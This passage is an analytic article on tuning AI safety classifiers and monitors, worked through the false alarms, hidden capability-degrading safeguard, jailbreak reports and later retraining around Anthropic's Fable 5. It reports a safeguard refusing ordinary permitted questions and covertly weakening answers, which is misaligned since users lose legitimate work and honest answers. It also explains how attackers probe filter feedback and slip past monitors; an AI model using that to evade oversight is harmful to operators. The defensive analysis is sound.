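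The team chose the threshold for a probe by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the false negative rate. The weights apply to rates rather than to individual errors, so if 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, they still imply that one miss is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

The cascade therefore benefits from a check that uses less compute and, probably, from a better combined curve. However, Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

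### Flags that count against an account

A false alarm can also do little harm if the system waits for more flags before acting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes using the topic classifier and reasoning monitor for cybersecurity. Suspicious use of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, could lead to a switch to a less capable model. OpenAI replaced this with blocks on individual messages, depending on the product and customer, and with reviews of accounts that collect enough flags. A review may end in a warning, restricted access or a ban.

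Suppose the filter flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages, independently of each other, and five flags lead to a review. An ordinary user who sends 100 messages has about a 0.3% chance of being reviewed. Someone who sends the same number but has 30% of them flagged would almost certainly be reviewed. The filter can therefore use a low threshold for each message without many ordinary users facing a review. But a review after several messages comes too late if the first answer was enough to cause harm.

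OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder response to users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can make the model itself refuse a wider range of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. A wrongly flagged user loses answers to some borderline requests but can still use the model.

Both methods reduce the burden of each flag, and a user's history may also reveal a pattern that no single message does, which would improve the ROC curve. However, the calculation above assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across users. A professional computer security tester may trigger a flag with every other question and soon look like an attacker.

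## Running a strict filter on real traffic

On most services, harmful requests are so rare that nearly everything a filter flags is harmless, even if the filter is accurate. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, which is about the refusal rate of Anthropic's final production system. Out of a million requests, it flags 9 or 10 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 2%.

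Each flag is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 1,900, which is the share of harmful prompts caught (0.95) divided by the FPR (0.0005). But those odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 53. On the Jev study's test, where 74% of the prompts were harmful, more than 99.9% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Precision on a test set, including the 64.7% that OpenAI published for its biology monitor, is therefore a poor guide to precision in use.

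A stricter setting makes each flag less reliable. If a lower threshold raised the share of harmful requests caught to 99% and the false positive rate to 1%, the filter would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million requests. Each extra harmful request caught would come with about 24,000 extra false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a miss could be catastrophic, but almost everyone affected by the system's response to a flag would be innocent.

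### Users, reviewers and accounts

Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month through a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A notice that accuses the user of breaking the rules will nearly always be wrong. It is better to explain what the system did and offer a way to report a mistake.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, checking the 510 flags from a million requests takes about 42 hours. At an FPR of 1%, checking takes more than 800 hours, and reviewers see about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. Reviewers may start clearing flags out of habit, so it makes sense to mix in known harmful examples and check that reviewers still notice them.

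An operator who banned every flagged account could ban about 50 innocent people for each guilty one. Waiting for a second flag could reduce these mistaken bans. If 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only harmful requests, and flags are independent, two flags in two requests from the same account raise the odds of guilt to about 36 to 1.

False alarms are concentrated among people such as professional security testers. If the filter flags 30% of a tester's harmless requests, each flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by only about 3, and five flags in a row leave those odds at about 1 to 300. An operator should compare an account with others doing similar work, and have someone read the flagged requests before punishing anyone.

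### A deliberately wide safety margin

Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). At first, requests flagged in any of these areas went to Claude Opus 4.8.

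In its launch post, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". They were especially broad in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), they blocked almost all biology queries at launch because waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the approach as a "safety margin". The classifiers are designed to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, and Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier launch. Such a margin can come from lowering the threshold or from training the classifier to treat borderline requests as harmful. Anthropic doesn't say how much it relied on each.

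Anthropic also argues that the margin protects against minor jailbreaks. If a trick makes requests look only slightly safer, the requests that newly get through come from the margin and are unlikely to do harm. Dangerous requests still score high enough for the filter to block them. The margin helps much less if a trick makes a blatantly harmful item look clearly safe, as Redwood's researchers did with a character's death that scored 0.10%. Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will get past the margin and considers those more serious.

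### How often the filter stepped in

Complaints began within a day. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Understanding AI describes asking "What is protein?" on 10 June and being switched to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

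Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* attributes a different figure to the company, 0.05% of queries. The two don't strictly conflict, because a session contains many queries and "less than 5%" is only an upper limit. But if each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the safeguards, a session would need about 100 queries to reach 5%. The session figure is safer to use because it comes directly from Anthropic's launch post.

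Independent testers found higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several organisations. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author, reports a result for exam questions.

| Source of the figure | What the filter screened | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Less than 5% |
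| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten tests of useful work | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Unnamed author | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |

These rates differ so much mainly because the testers sent different mixes of topics. An average can also hide how often the filter blocks particular topics. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but its score on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of those questions.

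The exam test used 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The user saw an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy".

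The test's author emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions on each subject, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The stronger finding is that the biology filter acted much like a topic classifier. The author warns that the test covers only one point in time, and that Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model.

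### Safeguards that users cannot see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard, hidden at launch, against people using it to develop frontier LLMs. It made Fable 5 less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or lightly retraining it, rather than switching models. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected traffic came from those organisations and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

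AI researchers objected that they could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. On 10 June, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can have a narrower target and very few false positives, so Anthropic could release it sooner, a choice it called "the wrong tradeoff".

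A visible switch tells an attacker whether each wording got through. If this feedback lets attackers reduce *d* from 4 to 3 in the bell-curve model, keeping the false negative rate at 1% raises the false positive rate from 4.7% to 25%. Hiding the safeguard makes a working attack harder to find, although it doesn't improve the classifier itself.

A false alarm does more harm when the system weakens its answer without telling the user. The user doesn't know to rephrase the question, use another model or report the error, and may draw false conclusions from the weakened answer. The operator also loses the reports that would reveal false alarms. Attackers who suspect a hidden safeguard can still check for it by comparing the answers with another model's, though this takes longer.

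An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic's help page says that it has since also started charging for some requests that the filter blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to blocked requests in biology, distillation and frontier LLM development, the areas where Anthropic says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. This makes probing the filter more expensive, but innocent users also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

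### The suspension and the new cyber classifier

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The suspension was a response to a legal order that changing the threshold would not have satisfied, but the order followed a report that concerned the filter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found they could do the same. It described the technique as a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work.

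Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily, an IT news site, reported problems with low-level programming in C, C++ and Rust. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block or a switch, although "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust.

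A lower threshold alone probably doesn't explain the change, although it would also block more attacks and cause more false alarms. Suppose the old classifier caught half of the requests that used the technique and blocked 1% of harmless coding requests. On the bell curves, lowering the threshold enough to catch 99% of the requests that used the technique would also block half of the harmless coding requests. The new training probably gave the filter a better trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms for this technique.

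It is unclear whether the new classifier also improved the filter against other attacks. The 99% figure covers one known method, and Anthropic published neither the old figure for that method nor a miss rate for cyberattacks in general. On other attacks, the new classifier could have a better curve, a worse one, or the same curve with a stricter operating point. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much protection was gained in exchange for the extra false alarms.

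### Fewer false alarms in biology

In early August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier caused about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology requests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much more likely to reach Fable 5.

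A looser threshold could account for the whole 85% cut in the FPR, but it would also increase misses. Suppose the launch filter had a *d* of 3 and blocked 90% of harmless biology questions. It would have missed about 1 in 100,000 harmful ones. Cutting the FPR by 85%, to 13.5%, with the same classifier would raise the FNR to about 2.9%. To keep the original FNR, the new classifier would need a *d* of about 5.4.

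Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. That would improve the trade-off curve between the two error rates. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving to allow more harmless requests. The rewritten constitution may also have changed which requests count as harmful, which would alter both error rates even if the classifier made the same decisions.

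Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. OpenAI published the recall of both stages of its 2025 biology filter, and Google DeepMind's researchers reported false positive and false negative rates for their Gemini probes. Those figures come from test sets, but similar figures from Anthropic for before and after August would have largely answered this question.

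By August, the system was also sending flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which made false alarms less harmful to users at any threshold.

### Newer models and verified users

For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Fewer false positives despite a wider margin suggest a better classifier, but part of the drop may come from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block. The filter now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches in compiled programs, which are more often a step in an attack.

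The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic can therefore report some of its lowest false positive rates in biology while still advising against Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. It intends to block many dual-use questions, so a virologist who asks a harmless dual-use question can lose access to the stronger model without raising the published rate. Judging the effect on biologists requires the share of their requests that the filter blocks, including the blocks Anthropic intended.

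In October 2026, Anthropic's help pages still listed virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that could trigger a switch on Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic also warned there of high switch rates for routine cybersecurity work. Claude Opus 5.5 had similar biology classifiers because it was more capable in biology than Opus 5.

Anthropic offers verification programmes for legitimate specialists. Its life sciences programme gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, with less restrictive biology safeguards. The filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 also use "trust signals" from users' accounts. Verification should lower the base rate of misuse among approved users, and their harmless questions would cause many false alarms under a strict filter. A looser filter for them makes sense as long as attackers can't pass the checks or steal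 an approved account.

### What to monitor

An operator should track the flag rate separately for each topic, product and type of user. A single average would have hidden the difference between mathematics and high-school biology on Fable 5. Logging which classifier caused each flag also helps. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic's API returns a category with each refusal, so customers can track this too.

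The operator can learn very little about misses from the flag rate. In the example with 10 harmful requests per million, the filter flags about 510 requests, and that number typically varies by about 23 by chance. If the filter started catching only half as many harmful requests, the total would fall by about 5. To detect this failure, the operator has to send a fixed set of known harmful items through the filter regularly and count how many it catches.

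Appeals help the operator find false alarms, especially if the operator records how often a reviewer agrees with the user. But many people will rephrase the question or leave without appealing, and attackers have no reason to report a miss. An operator who adjusts the filter only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too loose.

Finding the harmful requests that the filter missed also requires checking traffic it allowed. In the same example, about one allowed request in two million is harmful, so someone would have to read about six million allowed requests at random for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. It is more practical to label mainly the requests that a slower model scores as suspicious, and to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Checking only requests that scored just below the threshold would overlook harmful ones that scored far below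 it.

The operator can check past traffic only if it keeps the data. For Fable 5 and other models at that level, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to reduce false positives. Users lose some privacy as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

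Traffic also drifts as users and products change. Anthropic's classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a new feature can cause false alarms over text the user never typed. The flagged text may stay in the conversation and trigger the filter again when the user switches back. Counting affected conversations as well as flags helps show whether a rise in flags comes from many users or from a few who are blocked repeatedly by the same text.

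Some misses don't call for a stricter filter. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. An operator could use such scores to decide whether a miss justifies more false alarms for everyone.

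The operator needs to test the filter again after any change to the classifier, threshold, written rules or guarded model. Before release, it can run the old and new filters on the same traffic, let only the old one act, and label a sample of the requests on which they disagree. It should also test both filters on the same harmful items and run fresh attacks against the new one. Testers in Anthropic's launch bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but that was before the cyber and biology classifiers changed.
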